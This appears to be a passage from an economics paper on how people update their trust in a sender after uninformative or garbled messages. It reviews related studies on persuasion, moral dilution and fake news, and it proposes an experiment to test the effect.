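If people react to a speaker's empty messages as they do to empty draws from an urn, a distrusted speaker could gain trust by sending them. Suppose a receiver's trust in a sender is 0.30 and she gets ten garbled messages, which honest and dishonest senders are equally likely to send. With an α of 0.88, her trust would rise to 0.44, but it would fall to 0.65 if it had started at 0.90.

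Benjamin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about persuaders who can reveal or withhold evidence. A persuader may withhold even favourable evidence from an audience that already agrees with him, because any new information makes people neglect what they already believe. For the same reason, he may reveal mildly unfavourable evidence to an audience that disagrees with him. In their model, customers who neglect their earlier beliefs never permanently write off a firm with a bad record.

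These predictions depend on how the listener thinks about honesty. If she distinguishes between honest senders, liars and fools, the model predicts that her trust will move towards one third, so ten empty messages would barely change a starting value of 0.30. She usually has to guess how often honest and dishonest people send a given message. Participants in urn experiments know the corresponding rates, so a reaction that is clearly a mistake for them may be reasonable for her.

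*The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 participants, who judged good and bad people less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details. The effect was more robust for bad people. These results are consistent with a pull towards the middle, and they suggest that irrelevant details might help someone with a bad reputation. But the participants were judging people they read about, not people who were trying to win their trust.

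Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) measures trust in a source directly. Participants guessed the answer to a factual question, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that was either always right or always wrong then said that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. Because participants considered both equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about which kind of source it was. Yet they found the source more credible when its message suited their politics.

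Thaler's result shows that people can change their trust in a source after a message that should not affect it, though the change is more like wishful thinking than a pull towards even odds. But the sources had nothing to gain from being trusted. A closer test would tell participants how likely each sender was to be honest and how often messages were garbled, with the same rate for all senders. Participants would rate the sender's honesty before and after either a garbled message or a round with no message. If some started with a trust of 0.30 and others with 0.70, the experiment could also show whether empty messages raise trust, lower it or pull it towards the middle.
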